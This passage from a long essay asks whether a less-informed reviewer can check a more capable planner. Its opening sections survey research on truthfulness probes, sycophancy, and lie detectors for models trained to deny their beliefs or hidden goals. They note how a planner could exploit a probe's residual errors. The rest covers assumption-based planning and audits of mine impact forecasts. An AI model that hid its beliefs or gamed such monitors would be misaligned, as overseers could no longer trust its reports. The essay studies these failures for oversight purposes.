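But people know the answers to all these questions, so a probe that detected what a well-informed person would say would have scored as well as one that detected the truth. The result is encouraging about easy and hard questions, but it can't distinguish a direct translator from a simulator of a good enough human.

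Later results differ on how well probes transfer from one subject to another. *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks* (2025) reports that probes for different tasks rely on largely unrelated patterns and transfer poorly. In *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025), by contrast, probes trained on simple facts generally did better on exam questions than probes trained on the exam itself. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026) reports that probes transfer well among simple factual tasks but poorly to harder ones. In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026), probes that scored above 0.95 on their own kind of data failed to detect sycophantic falsehoods, in which a model tells people what they want to hear. That failure matters most here because sycophancy is the closest of these cases to the human simulator.

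Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, tested methods that train on easy questions or use no correct answers. When they added a character who agreed with one of two solutions to a mathematics problem, most methods became more than 10 percentage points less accurate. When the task was to judge whether political statements were factually correct, nearly all the methods' answers tracked the statements' political leaning more closely than their accuracy. The answers were also about as confident on political opinions as on mathematics. A reviewer might never discover such failures, because she would use these methods where she had no correct answers to check them against.

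A more natural test uses Chinese models whose developers trained them to censor sensitive topics, such as the 1989 Tiananmen Square protests. In *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation*, Casademunt, Cywiński and colleagues (2026) asked one of these models 90 questions ten times each, and its answers included 26% of the relevant facts. After honesty training on unrelated subjects, its answers included 73%. The training contained none of the missing facts, so the model must have known them already. No technique eliminated false answers. The researchers could calculate these percentages only because they had a list of the facts.

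### Detecting when a model is lying

A reviewer might not need a full reporter if she could tell when the planner's ordinary answers were lies. Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) point out in *Did you lie?* that many earlier tests of lie detection used models that may not have been lying. A model trained to give a false answer may come to believe it, or may repeat it without believing anything. Cooney and colleagues therefore trained 13 models to give answers that contradicted beliefs shown in their written reasoning. One of these models reasoned that the user was female, chose feminine endings when translating into French, and then denied knowing the user's gender.

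Three detectors that didn't read this reasoning had typically scored between 0.81 and 0.85 when researchers told ordinary models to lie. On the specially trained models, they scored between 0.50 and 0.65, and a score of 0.50 is no better than guessing. An AI judge that read the reasoning scored 0.82, partly because the researchers had selected models whose reasoning revealed that they were lying. Cooney and colleagues concluded that current detectors couldn't support confident claims about what a model believes.

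Four months later, Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026) reported much better results in *Telling FIBS*. They trained larger probes on 163,016 conversations, most of which contained enough information to show whether the model's last statement was false. They then compared two models that denied having the same hidden goal, one falsely and the other truthfully. With the models' reasoning removed, nothing in the text distinguished the lie from the truth, but the best probe reached an AUROC of 0.995. It caught 94% of the lies and wrongly flagged 3% of the honest denials. The probes also worked well in the setting where Cooney and colleagues' detectors had failed.

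This is the best evidence so far that training on statements people can check may carry over to statements they can't. But a model's goal is simpler to report than a river's condition in fifty years. A planner that searched for plans the probe would pass could also exploit the probe's remaining errors. If it tried 1,000 harmful plans, each with a false assurance, a probe that caught 94% would let about 60 through, and those are the ones the reviewer would see.

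It isn't always clear what a model believes. In *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026) collected 8,916 answers from models playing characters with false beliefs, such as a conspiracy theorist, to test whether probes would flag the falsehoods or follow the character's beliefs. They judged existing probes "far from reliable".

The closest existing system to the SmartVault's reporter may be the one in *Activation Oracles* (2025), a language model that answers plain questions about another model's internal activity. It could handle kinds of classification it wasn't trained on. But *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) shows that further training can leave such a system unable to detect the concepts it is supposed to reveal.

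### What a truthful forecast would leave to the reviewer

If one of these methods worked perfectly, the planner's greater knowledge would become an advantage to the reviewer. She could learn that the river would exceed the limit without having heard of sulfide-rich rock. The planner also wouldn't have to give an explanation she could follow or defend it in a debate.

She would still have to ask the right question. If she asked whether every noon sample would stay under 250 mg per litre, an honest planner with the night-release plan would say yes. Hollinsworth and colleagues' probes wouldn't flag this answer, because they are meant to detect statements the model believes are false, not true statements that mislead. She would have to ask about the river at all hours, and about any other harm that mattered to her.

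Christiano and colleagues limit their goal to questions that people already understand and that have clear answers. They accept that important things may happen that people have no way to ask about. They hope it will be enough to ask whether people are really safe and well, since people who stay safe can work out harder questions later. That could rule out the catastrophes Yudkowsky fears. It is less useful to an environmental agency, because its concerns are more specific and it may not think of all of them.

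The form of the question matters too. Friedl and colleagues define an honest answer as the one the agent considers most probable. A planner that estimated a 25% chance of a breach would therefore honestly answer that the river will stay under the limit. But in the earlier example the official should refuse the permit whenever that chance is above 20%, so she needs to ask for the probability.

An honest forecast can be wrong. Friedl and colleagues prove that honest and true answers are the same for a sufficiently capable agent with enough information, but a real planner may lack that information. Astronomers calculated Neptune's position before anyone had knowingly observed it, and their honest answer was off by about one degree. The company that hadn't heard about the farmers' pumps would also have given an honest forecast that was too low.

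## Checking the assumptions a plan depends on

The company's honest forecast was too low because it assumed that 900 litres a second would stay in the river all summer. An official could have caught this by asking a farmer how low the water gets in August. So a reviewer may not have to predict everything a plan would cause if she can find and test its few critical assumptions. An assumption is critical if its being false would make the plan fail or do harm.

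For the mine, she can work out how far off each number in the mixing formula would have to be, with the others unchanged, for the river to exceed 250 mg per litre.

| Number in the formula | Assumed value | River exceeds the limit if it is |
|---|---|---|
| River flow (litres per second) | 900 | below 595 |
| Sulfate already in the river (mg per litre) | 40 | above 111 |
| Mine flow (litres per second) | 100 | above 151 |
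| Sulfate in mine water (mg per litre) | 1,500 | above 2,140 |

The natural sulfate would have to nearly triple, so she can probably ignore it. The river only has to lose a third of its flow, which could easily happen in a dry summer. For the mine water, she only needs to know whether its sulfate could exceed 2,140 mg per litre, not the exact concentration.

### Assumption-based planning

While helping the US Army plan for the decades after the Cold War, RAND, an American research institute, developed a procedure for finding critical assumptions. *Assumption-Based Planning* (Dewar, Builder and colleagues, 1993) divides the procedure into five steps, starting from an existing plan.

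Planners begin by listing the important assumptions, those that would force them to change the plan significantly if false. For example, the Army's assumption that its long-range weapons would be effective was important by this definition. The Army also expected to fight alongside allies and had spent heavily on preparing for it, but that assumption wasn't important because the Army would have operated in the same way without them.

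Next, planners identify the vulnerable assumptions, meaning those that a plausible event could make false within the period the plan covers. For an Army plan reaching 25 to 30 years ahead, RAND asked 16 experts to imagine waking after 30 years asleep and guessing what the Army now did by asking ten yes-or-no questions about the world. Their questions showed which changes they thought possible. Dewar and colleagues started with 23 assumptions and selected four for closer study.

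The third step is to set signposts, events or thresholds that clearly show an assumption becoming more or less secure. Royal Dutch/Shell was considering a multibillion-dollar gas platform in the North Atlantic, assuming that gas prices would stay high. Its planners realised that better relations between the Soviet Union and the West could bring cheap Soviet gas into Europe, so they identified politicians who might lead such a change, including Mikhail Gorbachev. At the mine, a signpost might be rising sulfate in test wells beside the pit.

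The last two steps prepare responses. Shaping actions are meant to control whether an assumption fails, while hedging actions prepare for its failure. The mining company could pay farmers to pump less water in August as a shaping action, and set aside land and money for a treatment plant as a hedge. If the plant takes two years to build and the wells would give only six months' warning, the company has to start building before anything goes wrong. The agency could make that early start a condition of the permit.

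The procedure works best on a plan that already reflects difficult choices. When Dewar and colleagues tried it on a ranked list of equipment the Army would want if it had no budget limit, they found only very general assumptions. This helps a reviewer, because a permit application is usually a finished plan.

### Twelve assumptions

Suppose a plan works only if 12 independent assumptions are all true. Nine of them each have a probability of 0.99 and the other three 0.8. The plan then works with probability

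0.99⁹ × 0.8³ ≈ 0.47.

If the reviewer confirms the three weak assumptions, the probability that all twelve hold rises to 0.99⁹, or 0.91. Confirming the nine strong ones instead would raise it only to 0.51.

Her checks don't improve the plan. There is a 49% chance that at least one of the three weak assumptions is false, in which case she would reject the plan or send it back. Real tests are also fallible. If each of hers misses a false assumption one time in five, a plan that passes all three has a 79% chance of working.

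Assumptions are often correlated. If the three weak ones are always true or false together, perhaps because they all rely on the same groundwater survey, the plan works with probability 0.73 before any checks, and one check settles all three. If no two of them fail together, the probability is 0.37. Something similar can happen when the company needs both a full river and a dry pit, because the wet weather that fills the river also floods the pit.

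Correlated failures do more damage when a plan relies on backups. Suppose a treatment plant and a storage pond each work 80% of the time, and either is enough to protect the river. The river is protected 96% of the time if they fail independently, but only 80% of the time if the same storms always disable both.

An assumption missing from the list can undo the benefit of checking. If the plan also depends on a thirteenth assumption with a probability of 0.8, its chance of working after the three checks is 0.73, but the reviewer still believes it is 0.91. With the earlier values for the mine (+100 if the river stays under the limit and −400 if it doesn't), she thinks the permit is worth about +55 when it is worth about −35.

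### The key assumptions check

Intelligence analysts test their conclusions with a similar method, the key assumptions check, in which they write down what they are taking for granted and question each item. In *Assessing the Value of Structured Analytic Techniques in the U.S. Intelligence Community*, Artner, Girven and Bruce describe a CIA assessment whose writers identified four assumptions behind a widely held view. For each assumption, the writers weighed the evidence on both sides, considered what would follow if it were wrong, and looked for signs that it had once been true but no longer was.

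There is very little evidence that checking assumptions improves judgment. Artner and colleagues found little or no proof that any particular technique of this kind worked, and the few earlier experiments had mixed results. In their sample of 29 CIA assessments, six clearly used such techniques and only one used an assumptions check. Across the agencies they studied, papers that used the techniques generally considered a wider range of outcomes, but Artner and colleagues didn't measure whether those papers were more accurate.

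*Improving the Analysis of Foreign Affairs* found moderate to strong evidence for three of the 12 techniques it evaluated, but not for the key assumptions check. In *Boosting intelligence analysts' judgment accuracy*, Mandel, Karvetski and Dhami (2018) also noted that intelligence organisations recommend methods that nobody has rigorously tested. Dewar and colleagues offer no stronger evidence for assumption-based planning. They argue that nothing done in the short term can prove a planning method works, and they judge theirs by whether planners find it useful.

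An example in the guide *Key Assumptions Check* shows how the technique can fail. During the Washington sniper attacks of 2002, the prevailing theory was that a white man with military training was driving a white van. The guide points out that the suburbs had more than 70,000 registered white vans, so the van was a weak clue. But even with hindsight, it rates the assumption that the sniper was acting alone as "highly likely", although he had an accomplice. An investigator who tested only the least certain assumptions would have missed this error.

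### Confirming a predictor with less data

In *Interactive Proofs for Verifying Machine Learning*, Goldwasser, Rothblum and colleagues (2020) measured how much less data it takes to check a prediction rule than to learn one, in a formal mathematical setting. A learner studies many labelled examples and proposes a rule for predicting the labels of new ones. A verifier with fewer examples must confirm that the rule's error rate is within a small amount ε of the best that any rule in an agreed family can achieve. The two can exchange messages, and the verifier must be unlikely to accept a bad rule, however the learner lies.

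About 1,000 random examples are usually enough to measure the rule's own error rate to within three percentage points, however complicated the family of rules. Finding out how well the best rule would do is much harder. As Goldwasser and colleagues point out, an error rate of 15% could be excellent or terrible, depending on the alternatives.

The learner can help by proving that no rule does much better than its own. Suppose the mining company predicts that rock will pollute if its sulfide content is above a certain cut-off. It shows the official that 10% of samples contain less than 1% sulfide but pollute anyway, while another 10% contain more than 2% but don't pollute. Any cut-off of 1% or more misclassifies all of the first group, and any lower cut-off misclassifies all of the second, so every cut-off is wrong at least 10% of the time. If the company's cut-off is wrong 11% of the time,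 it is within one percentage point of the best. The official can confirm these percentages with a modest number of random samples, without searching for the best cut-off herself.

The gap between learning and checking grows with the number of cut-offs. Learning separate cut-offs for d kinds of rock takes roughly d examples, but checking them takes only about √d. For 10,000 cut-offs, that is about 100 examples instead of 10,000, ignoring constant and logarithmic factors. The verifier tests whether the overall pattern of errors matches the learner's claims instead of estimating each percentage separately. But she gets a weaker guarantee, that the error rate is at most twice the best possible plus ε.

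Goldwasser and colleagues also constructed a family of rules for which checking requires as many examples as learning, up to a logarithmic factor. Each rule labels exactly half of a large set of items "safe". If all the items are actually dangerous, the best rule is the one whose "safe" items come up least often, and the verifier can't confirm which rule that is without learning a lot about how often different items come up.

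Mutreja and Shafer (2022) later proved a limit on this saving in *PAC Verification of Statistical Algorithms*. A verifier that must work for any source of examples needs at least about √d ÷ ε² of them, where d is the family's VC dimension, the largest number of items that its rules can label in every possible way. Learning takes about d ÷ ε² examples, so the saving is at most quadratic. Mutreja and Shafer also removed the factor of two from the guarantee for a family that includes rules with many cut-offs.

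Their lower bound doesn't cover every situation. *On the Power of Interactive Proofs for Learning* (2024) describes ways to use fewer examples when each item has one fixed label and the learner has unlimited computing power. In *Testing Distributions Against Bounded Distinguishers*, Bun, Desai and Ferreira Pinto (2026) give checking methods for rules made from rectangles in several dimensions, and another lower bound. Checking that needs few examples can still take a lot of work. According to *Publicly-Verifiable Certificates for Statistical Algorithms* (2026), a verifier who can ask only for averages, and only in public, needs a number of questions that grows exponentially with √d.

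These results show that a reviewer with less data than the planner can sometimes check the planner's work. They are less useful for a fifty-year mine, because nobody can collect random examples from the future. The reviewer also has to take the family of rules as given. An official could correctly confirm that the company had found nearly the best sulfide cut-off and never learn that a rule based on something other than sulfide would work much better.

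### Who writes the list

The company knows its own plan best, but it may not want to draw attention to a weak assumption. It may also be unaware of some of its assumptions. In the Army plan, 15 of the 23 assumptions were explicit, and Dewar and colleagues had to infer the other eight. Of the examples they published, they later thought only the implicit ones were arguably important. An agency that relies on the company's list could therefore miss the assumptions it most needs to check.

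Dewar and colleagues look for implicit assumptions by asking what would have to be true for each choice in a plan to make sense. An official can likewise work out that if the company proposes to release its water untreated, it must be assuming that the water will contain less than 2,140 mg of sulfate per litre. She can calculate that figure without knowing about the sulfide-rich band in the east wall, and then ask for rock samples from every wall.

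The company could also hide a weak assumption among hundreds of harmless ones, much as a planner can hide a flaw in a long argument. Dewar and colleagues suggest shortening an excessive list by dropping the assumptions with the lowest risk, which is roughly an assumption's importance multiplied by its chance of failing. They want an organisation's leaders to approve these cuts. For a permit, the agency would have to make the cuts, because the company has an interest in which assumptions are dropped.

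It also matters who watches the signposts. Dewar and colleagues warn that somebody may fake them. If the only signpost is a noon sample from the river, a company that releases its water at night will never trigger it.

### Assumptions missing from the list

Dewar and colleagues admit that nobody can know when a list of assumptions is complete. They think that finding the assumptions takes detailed knowledge of the organisation, but that outsiders may be better at spotting changes that could make them false. A farmer who has never read a mining application could object as soon as he heard that the plan relied on 900 litres a second in August.

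The official who misunderstood limestone would have more trouble. She might correctly list the assumption about sulfate in the mine water as important, then decide it was safe and check something else. The procedure can direct her to a fact she lacks, but it can't correct the misunderstanding that makes her think she doesn't need it.

She could also miss an assumption that isn't one of the numbers in her formula. The formula is accurate only if the two streams mix fully and all the mine's sulfate reaches the river through the discharge pipe. She could test all four numbers and never think about water seeping out of the waste heap.

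A list of assumptions can improve with use. Dewar and colleagues carry important assumptions over from one round of planning to the next, and an agency could add any that had failed in forecasts for earlier mines. This would help it catch familiar mistakes, but not new ones that an unusual plan might involve.

### Assumptions that fail in combination

Checking assumptions one at a time can miss a dangerous combination. In the earlier example, the 1,900 mg of sulfate per litre of mine water and the 650 litres a second left in the river are each on the safe side of their limit in the table, so the official would accept both, even though together they break the legal limit.

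If each of a plan's 12 assumptions could fail, there are 4,095 possible combinations of failures (2ᴹ − 1 for M assumptions). Dewar and colleagues recommend considering each assumption separately unless there is a clear reason to examine a particular combination, because considering every combination would paralyse the planners. Examining only pairs is more manageable, since there are 66 of them.

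For the mine, the official can take a shortcut and put the worst plausible value of every number into the formula at once. Worsening any number always raises the river's sulfate, so if the result is still under 250, every milder combination is safe too. If it is over 250, she has to estimate how likely the bad values are to occur together.

This shortcut requires a formula that connects the assumptions, and for many plans nobody has one. The engineers who built permanent dams in Nepal could have confirmed beforehand that the concrete would hold and that farmers along the canal shared their water. But the new dams gave farmers near the source less reason to share. To foresee this, a reviewer would have had to predict how the plan would change the behavior of the people it relied on.

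## How accurate environmental impact forecasts were and how agencies reviewed them

Public authorities have been reviewing forecasts like the mining company's for more than fifty years. The proponent (whoever wants approval for the project) often supplies the forecast, and the reviewing agency usually knows less about the project than the proponent does. Once the project is running, auditors can compare the forecast with what happened.

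### How an assessment works

An environmental impact assessment forecasts a project's effects on its surroundings before an authority decides whether to allow it. Mohd Radzuan and Martin (2024), in *An evaluation of air quality impact prediction performance*, divide the forecasting into four stages: identifying possible effects, estimating their size, judging how much they matter, and proposing ways to reduce them (mitigation). For a mine, that might mean listing sulfate as a possible pollutant, estimating how much would reach the river, comparing the result with the legal limit, and proposing a liner under the waste heap.

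In Britain, the developer submits the forecasts in an environmental statement. In the United States, the National Environmental Policy Act of 1969 (NEPA) requires federal agencies to prepare an environmental impact statement for major actions, including permits, that would significantly affect the environment. For a mine, the company tests the rock and water and sometimes models the pollution, and the agency relies heavily on that work. NEPA makes an agency consider a project's effects but doesn't stop it from approving a harmful project. Limits such as the sulfate standard come from other laws.

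### Forecasts compared with results

For *Auditing the Assessment of the Environmental Impacts of Planning Projects*, Wood, Dipper and Jones (2000) visited sites, interviewed people and studied documents from 28 British projects that had received planning permission. The projects' environmental statements contained 865 predictions, and the auditors could check 488 (56%). Of those, 383 (79%) were accurate or nearly accurate. Only six impacts occurred that weren't predicted in the statements.

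The 79% applies only to predictions that somebody could check. The share of all predictions that were accurate could be anywhere from 44%, if every unchecked one was wrong, to 88%, if every unchecked one was right.

An earlier audit of Australian impact statements, which Buckley published in 1991, gave a lower figure. Predictions specific enough to test with numbers were 44% accurate on average. *Dealing with uncertainty in impact assessment*, by EIANZ, the professional institute for environmental practitioners in Australia and New Zealand, describes the results of such studies as mixed. Assessors rarely miss an impact altogether, but they often overestimate or underestimate its size. A reviewer can therefore put some trust in the list of impacts, but less in their predicted sizes, which her decision often depends on.

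Forecasts of benefits can be wrong too. *Years late and millions short* (Collard, Dempsey and colleagues, 2023) compared the promised and actual benefits of three coal mines in British Columbia, all in habitat critical to endangered caribou. The mines delivered 59% of the forecast jobs and 34% of the forecast tax revenue. Officials often justify approving such projects by saying that the economic benefits outweigh the harm to wildlife, so an inflated jobs forecast can change the decision even if the forecast of harm is correct.

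If the imaginary mine beside the river had a shortfall like the one in jobs, the value of a clean mine would fall from 100 to 59, and the break-even chance of a breach would fall from 20% to about 13%. At a 15% chance of a breach, the official would approve the mine using the company's figures, although its expected value with the shortfall would be about −10.

### Water pollution at American mines

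*Comparison of Predicted and Actual Water Quality at Hardrock Mines* (Kuipers, Maest and colleagues, 2006) is the audit closest to the imaginary mine. Hardrock mines produce metals such as gold and copper. Earthworks, a group that campaigns against damaging mining, published the study. The lead authors were consultants, a mining engineer and a geochemist.

Kuipers and colleagues identified 183 large hardrock mines that had operated in the United States since 1975. They obtained impact statements or shorter environmental assessments for 71 of them and compared the forecasts for 25 with later measurements of water quality. At 19 of the 25, mining had raised pollution in surface water or groundwater above a legal standard.

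| Result | Surface water | Groundwater |
|---|---|---|
| Mines where mining caused pollution above a standard | 15 of 25 (60%) | 13 of 25 (52%) |
| Of these, mines that had forecast a low impact with mitigation | 11 of 15 (73%) | 10 of 13 (77%) |

The second row leaves out the mines that stayed within the standards, so it doesn't show how often favourable forecasts were wrong. For surface water, 18 mines had forecast a low impact and had a known result. Of these, 11 (61%) broke the standards and seven stayed within them.

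Nearly every impact statement forecast acceptable water quality once mitigation was in place. Kuipers and colleagues point out that, with some exceptions such as water left in the pit, the agency could not have approved the mine otherwise. A reviewer can learn very little about which mines are safe from a forecast that every applicant must make. The forecast resembles the unverifiable claims that economists have studied, except that the law requires every applicant to make the same one.

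The study found three kinds of failure, and some mines had more than one. Mitigation failed at 16 mines, the companies misjudged the chemistry of the rock at 11, and they misjudged the movement or amount of water at 6. Four mines had all three problems. At seven others, failed mitigation was the only cause the study identified.

Most of the mitigation failures were leaks, spills or failed embankments, which occurred at nine mines. None of the 25 companies had tested in the field or laboratory how much their mitigation would improve the water. Kuipers and colleagues concluded that these forecasts seemed to rest on unstated assumptions or professional judgment. An official could have noticed the missing tests without knowing any chemistry. If an application says that a liner will keep the river clean, the official can ask how often similar liners have leaked.

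The official in the imaginary case would have missed two of the errors about water. At Greens Creek in Alaska and Jerritt Canyon in Nevada, the streams that were forecast to dilute the pollution carried less water than expected. At Mineral Hill in Montana, about ten times as much water drained from the underground workings as the company had forecast.

At the Zortman and Landusky mine in Montana, engineers designed for a storm expected only once in 100 years. At least four storms exceeded that size in 25 years. If the engineers' estimate had been right and the storms were independent, the chance of four or more such storms would have been less than 1 in 5,000, so the estimate was almost certainly wrong.

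Standard tests could also get the chemistry wrong. At the McLaughlin mine in California, tests suggested that 92% of the waste rock was neutral or able to neutralise acid. Acid drainage developed anyway, and sulfate in wells below the waste heaps reached 5,000 mg per litre, 20 times the limit for the imaginary river.

The 25 mines weren't a random sample. Kuipers and colleagues chose them partly because their water records were easy to obtain, and polluting mines tend to have more records. The team included mines without known problems to offset this, but the share that broke the standards could still be higher than for mines in general. The 60% also counts slight and severe breaches alike, so it can't simply replace the chance of a breach in the official's calculation.

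### Why the audits disagree

The audits defined success differently. Wood and colleagues judged individual predictions, many of which may have concerned minor effects, while Kuipers and colleagues asked whether a whole mine had broken a standard. Suppose a statement contains 20 predictions and 19 are right, but the wrong one is that the river will stay clean. The statement would score 95% by Wood's method but fail by Kuipers's. Buckley's 44% is even harder to compare because it measures how close the predictions came on average, not how many were right.

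Predicting the direction of an effect is easier than predicting its size. *Predicted and observed impacts of COVID-19 lockdowns* compared forecasts from a Scottish and a Welsh health assessment with later data. It tested whether effects had gone in the expected direction, but not whether the assessors had judged their size correctly. By that test, a forecast that a mine would raise sulfate in a river would count as correct whether the level reached 60 or 600 mg per litre. The people who made the comparison had also worked on the original assessments.

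*Environmental auditing*, a study of artificial waterways in Western Australia, distinguishes an audit of predictions from an audit of compliance, which checks whether developers and officials followed the conditions of approval. The two can give very different results. At McLaughlin, sulfate and, at times, several metals exceeded standards in streams, but regulators recorded no violations of surface-water rules because of how they calculated the natural level of pollution.

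Nobody can show that a vague prediction, such as "some effect on groundwater is possible", was wrong, so a company that writes this way can avoid a bad audit score. EIANZ also notes that report writers tend not to admit how uncertain their forecasts are, perhaps because they want to seem confident or avoid challenge. A reviewer who can't make a forecast herself can still insist on one with a number, a date and a sampling location, so that someone can later check whether it was right.

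An auditor cannot check even a precise forecast if nobody measured the result. Kuipers and colleagues spent about 16 months collecting NEPA documents, found no single public archive of them, and had great difficulty getting the technical reports behind them. They found no earlier document that compared the forecasts in such documents with actual water quality. *Biodiversity Monitoring in Impact Assessment Follow-up* describes a large mine in the Brazilian Amazon whose early plant surveys mostly recorded what grew there. The company began building a monitoring grid between 2007 and 2012, but the programme did not aim to detect change by comparing surveys over time until 2015. Construction had begun years before that, so a comparison could miss the first damage.

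Some results take decades to appear. At the Lone Tree mine in Nevada, the company had pumped out so much groundwater that pollution might not show until the water table recovered, and an auditor who visited too early would count a failed forecast as a success. At Greens Creek, the forecasts put pollution too far in the future. A 2003 statement expected acid drainage from the processing waste to appear after 10 to 33 years by one method or 500 by another, but metal-rich water was already seeping from that waste, the waste rock or both.

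Another limitation of all these audits is that they can examine only projects that went ahead. Suppose one agency receives 100 applications for mines, 40 of which would pollute. It rejects 20 of those 40 and approves the remaining 80 mines, so 25% of the mines it approves pollute. Another agency receives 100 applications, 25 of which would pollute, and approves them all. An auditor would find the same 25% in both places, even though the first agency prevented 20 polluting mines and the second prevented none.

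Selection can also make honest forecasts look worse than they are. Some forecasts are too favourable by chance, and agencies are more likely to approve those projects. The top-scored plan in a list tends to have an inflated score for the same reason. A record of over-optimism among approved projects therefore doesn't prove that companies lied.

### What reviewers check

Completeness is the easiest thing for a reviewer to check. Mohd Radzuan and Martin graded the air-quality forecasts in 20 Indian assessments from 2015 to 2022, five each from industry, infrastructure, mining and power. They used a checklist with six criteria for each stage, such as whether the assessors had measured the existing air quality and explained their methods. The assessments were weakest at judging significance and planning mitigation. The grades measure how well the assessors did and described the work, so a report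 could get excellent grades even if pollution never matched its forecast.

A checklist can nevertheless expose an important gap. *Same law, diverging practice* examined reviews by the two US agencies that protect endangered species. The part most often missing was an analysis of how much harm the agencies had already authorised in the same area. The agencies had no shared database of their past decisions, so this harm was hard to add up, and no company is well placed to supply the missing information. If eight mines would each raise the sulfate in a river by 30 mg per litre from a starting level of 40, each would look harmless on its own, but together they would raise it to 280.

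The clearest evidence that reviewers change forecasts comes from the National Marine Fisheries Service. Other federal agencies must consult it about projects that may affect protected sea animals and most fish that migrate between rivers and the sea. The agency behind a project, or the one permitting it, first states the effect it expects, and the Service then reaches its own conclusion. *Novel data show expert wildlife agencies are important to endangered species protection* (Evans, Malcom and Li, 2019) analysed all 24,893 consultations that the Service recorded between 2000 and 2017.

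The Service agreed with the other agency's conclusion 79% of the time. In 22 consultations, covering 14 species, it found that a project would jeopardise a species when the other agency had expected no effect or no likely harm. It found jeopardy in only 72 consultations altogether, so without the review, nearly a third of those projects might have gone ahead unchanged. The Service didn't have to stop any of the 72 projects, because each could proceed with changes that reduced or offset the harm.

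Evans and colleagues had no data on what happened to the animals. They assumed that the Service was right whenever it disagreed with an agency, though they acknowledged that it might not always be. Two of the three worked at or were affiliated with Defenders of Wildlife, a conservation group. Evans and colleagues report that agencies underestimated effects in 71% of disagreements, but their published counts show 11,115 overestimates and 3,481 underestimates. The evidence from the 22 serious disagreements doesn't depend on that percentage, but it does depend on the Service having judged those cases correctly.

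The Service's biologists may know less than the Army's engineers about building a dock, but they know more about salmon. As with the hunters who knew where to find whales, each side had part of the knowledge the plan required, so this isn't a pure case of a weaker reviewer correcting a stronger planner. The consultations therefore support using a reviewer who is strong on the subject that matters, even if she is weak on the rest of the project.

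There is much less evidence that reviewers check a company's calculations by repeating them. Rerunning a river model with the same inputs would catch a programming mistake, but it would reproduce any error in the inputs. The official in the imaginary case would get 186 mg per litre every time she reran the mixing formula with the wrong figure for the mine water. To find that error, she would need her own sample, a different source of information or a reason to try a higher number.

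### Changes to American law

Recent legal changes give US agencies more freedom in how they review a forecast. Opponents of a project can ask a court to overturn an approval that rests on a poor impact statement, but in May 2025 the Supreme Court told judges to interfere less. It did so in *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County*, a case about a proposed railway in Utah. According to the Council on Environmental Quality's *Removal of National Environmental Policy Act Implementing Regulations* (2026), courts must now give "substantial deference" to an agency's reasonable conclusions, and should generally let the agency decide how far to trace indirect effects and whether to examine other projects separate in time or place.

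The Supreme Court argued that strict judges had made agencies so afraid of lawsuits that they took more and more time to write longer and longer statements. A longer statement isn't necessarily more accurate, and an agency with one modeller might do better to have that person study the river than defend every page in court. But a judge who defers to the agency is less likely to notice that it accepted a bad forecast.

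The Council, an advisory body in the White House, issued rules in 1978 that applied across the federal government. It based them on a 1977 order by President Carter, which President Trump revoked in January 2025. The Council concluded that it had no authority to bind other agencies without the order. It removed its rules in April 2025 and confirmed the removal in January 2026.

One of those rules, as Kuipers and colleagues describe it, required an agency that lacked important information to say so and explain why it mattered. The agency had to obtain the information unless the cost was exorbitant or nobody knew how. If it couldn't, it had to summarise the existing evidence and assess the possible harm by generally accepted scientific methods. NEPA itself still requires reliable data and scientific integrity, but agencies now write their own procedures for meeting those requirements.

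The change most relevant to mines came from the Department of the Interior, whose Bureau of Land Management managed the land for about two-thirds of the large mines subject to NEPA in Kuipers and colleagues' count. The department already accepted the shorter environmental assessments from applicants. Its *National Environmental Policy Act Implementing Regulations* (2026), which took effect on 24 February 2026, also let applicants write full impact statements if the responsible official agrees. Congress had told agencies in 2023 to set up procedures for applicants to prepare both kinds of document.

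An applicant can't write the final decision. The official is responsible for the accuracy, scope and content of the statement and must evaluate it independently before using it. She must verify that the analysis and its methods meet the department's standards, and record how she reached that conclusion. She can ask for more information, change the methods or refuse to use the statement at any time. If her office lacks the expertise, she can rely on another agency to verify the analysis. An interim version allowed this only when the significance of an effect was unclear, but the department dropped that condition.

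The applicant must hand over all relevant studies, surveys and technical reports and certify that the material is complete. This could help when a company wants to withhold results from its worst borehole, because the official can demand a study without knowing that it exists. But if the company leaves the study out anyway, she may never find out. A company or its contractor must also disclose any financial interest in the outcome, while a contractor working for the department must declare that it has none.

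The rule doesn't require officials to rerun an applicant's model or take their own samples. An official could check that the mixing formula is standard and that every required report is included, then approve a forecast that assumes a flow of 900 litres a second in a river that falls to 650. How much the independent evaluation protects the river will depend on how individual offices carry it out. Results from mines approved under the rule won't be available for years.

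### Whether a better-informed reviewer would have helped

Kuipers and colleagues' case studies include a few failures that a more knowledgeable reviewer might have prevented. At the Golden Sunlight mine in Montana, a test before the 1981 impact statement showed that the ore could produce acid. The statement dismissed the result because the laboratory had ground the sample much more finely than the mine would, and because old workings on the site hadn't produced acid. The laboratory had said only that grinding generally made a difference. Acid later drained from the waste rock, the ore piles and the tunnels. A reviewer who understood the test could have asked for another with coarser rock.

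At the Zortman and Landusky mines, neither the company nor the agencies had the crucial facts. The 1979 impact statements included no chemical tests of the rock, on the assumption that the company would mine only oxidised ore, which has already lost most of its sulfide. The company later built embankments in stream valleys with rock that contained sulfide, and acid drained from them. A reviewer who knew as much as the company would have made the same mistake, but one who knew less chemistry might have prevented the drainage by insisting on testing the assumption or by limiting the permit to oxidised ore.

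Such cases make it hard to use the record to test whether a reviewer must know as much as the planner. A forecast that failed because nobody understood the rock is not evidence about the gap in knowledge between company and agency. The audits also compare results with what companies wrote, which may not be what their engineers expected. A company that privately expected a leak could have submitted the same forecast as one that trusted its liner. None of the audits compared well-informed and poorly informed agencies reviewing similar projects, which would be a much more direct test.

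Premise 5, that the planner predicts better, doesn't automatically apply to the forecast in an application. Kuipers and colleagues found that forecasts were closer to the actual results when they left out the effects of mitigation. Of the 15 mines that polluted surface water, at most 4 had been forecast to have a low impact before allowing for mitigation, compared with 11 afterwards. An official who gave companies no credit for untested mitigation would therefore have predicted the pollution at these mines better than the companies' final forecasts did, without knowing more about the rock than the companies. But she would also have been too pessimistic about some of the mines that stayed clean.

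It might have helped reviewers to use an even simpler rule and flag any mine that was close to surface water, or discharged into it, and had rock with a moderate or high potential to produce acid or release other pollutants. They could have applied this rule with a map and a laboratory report. Kuipers and colleagues identified 13 such mines, of which 11 (85%) broke a surface-water standard, compared with 4 of the other 12 (33%).

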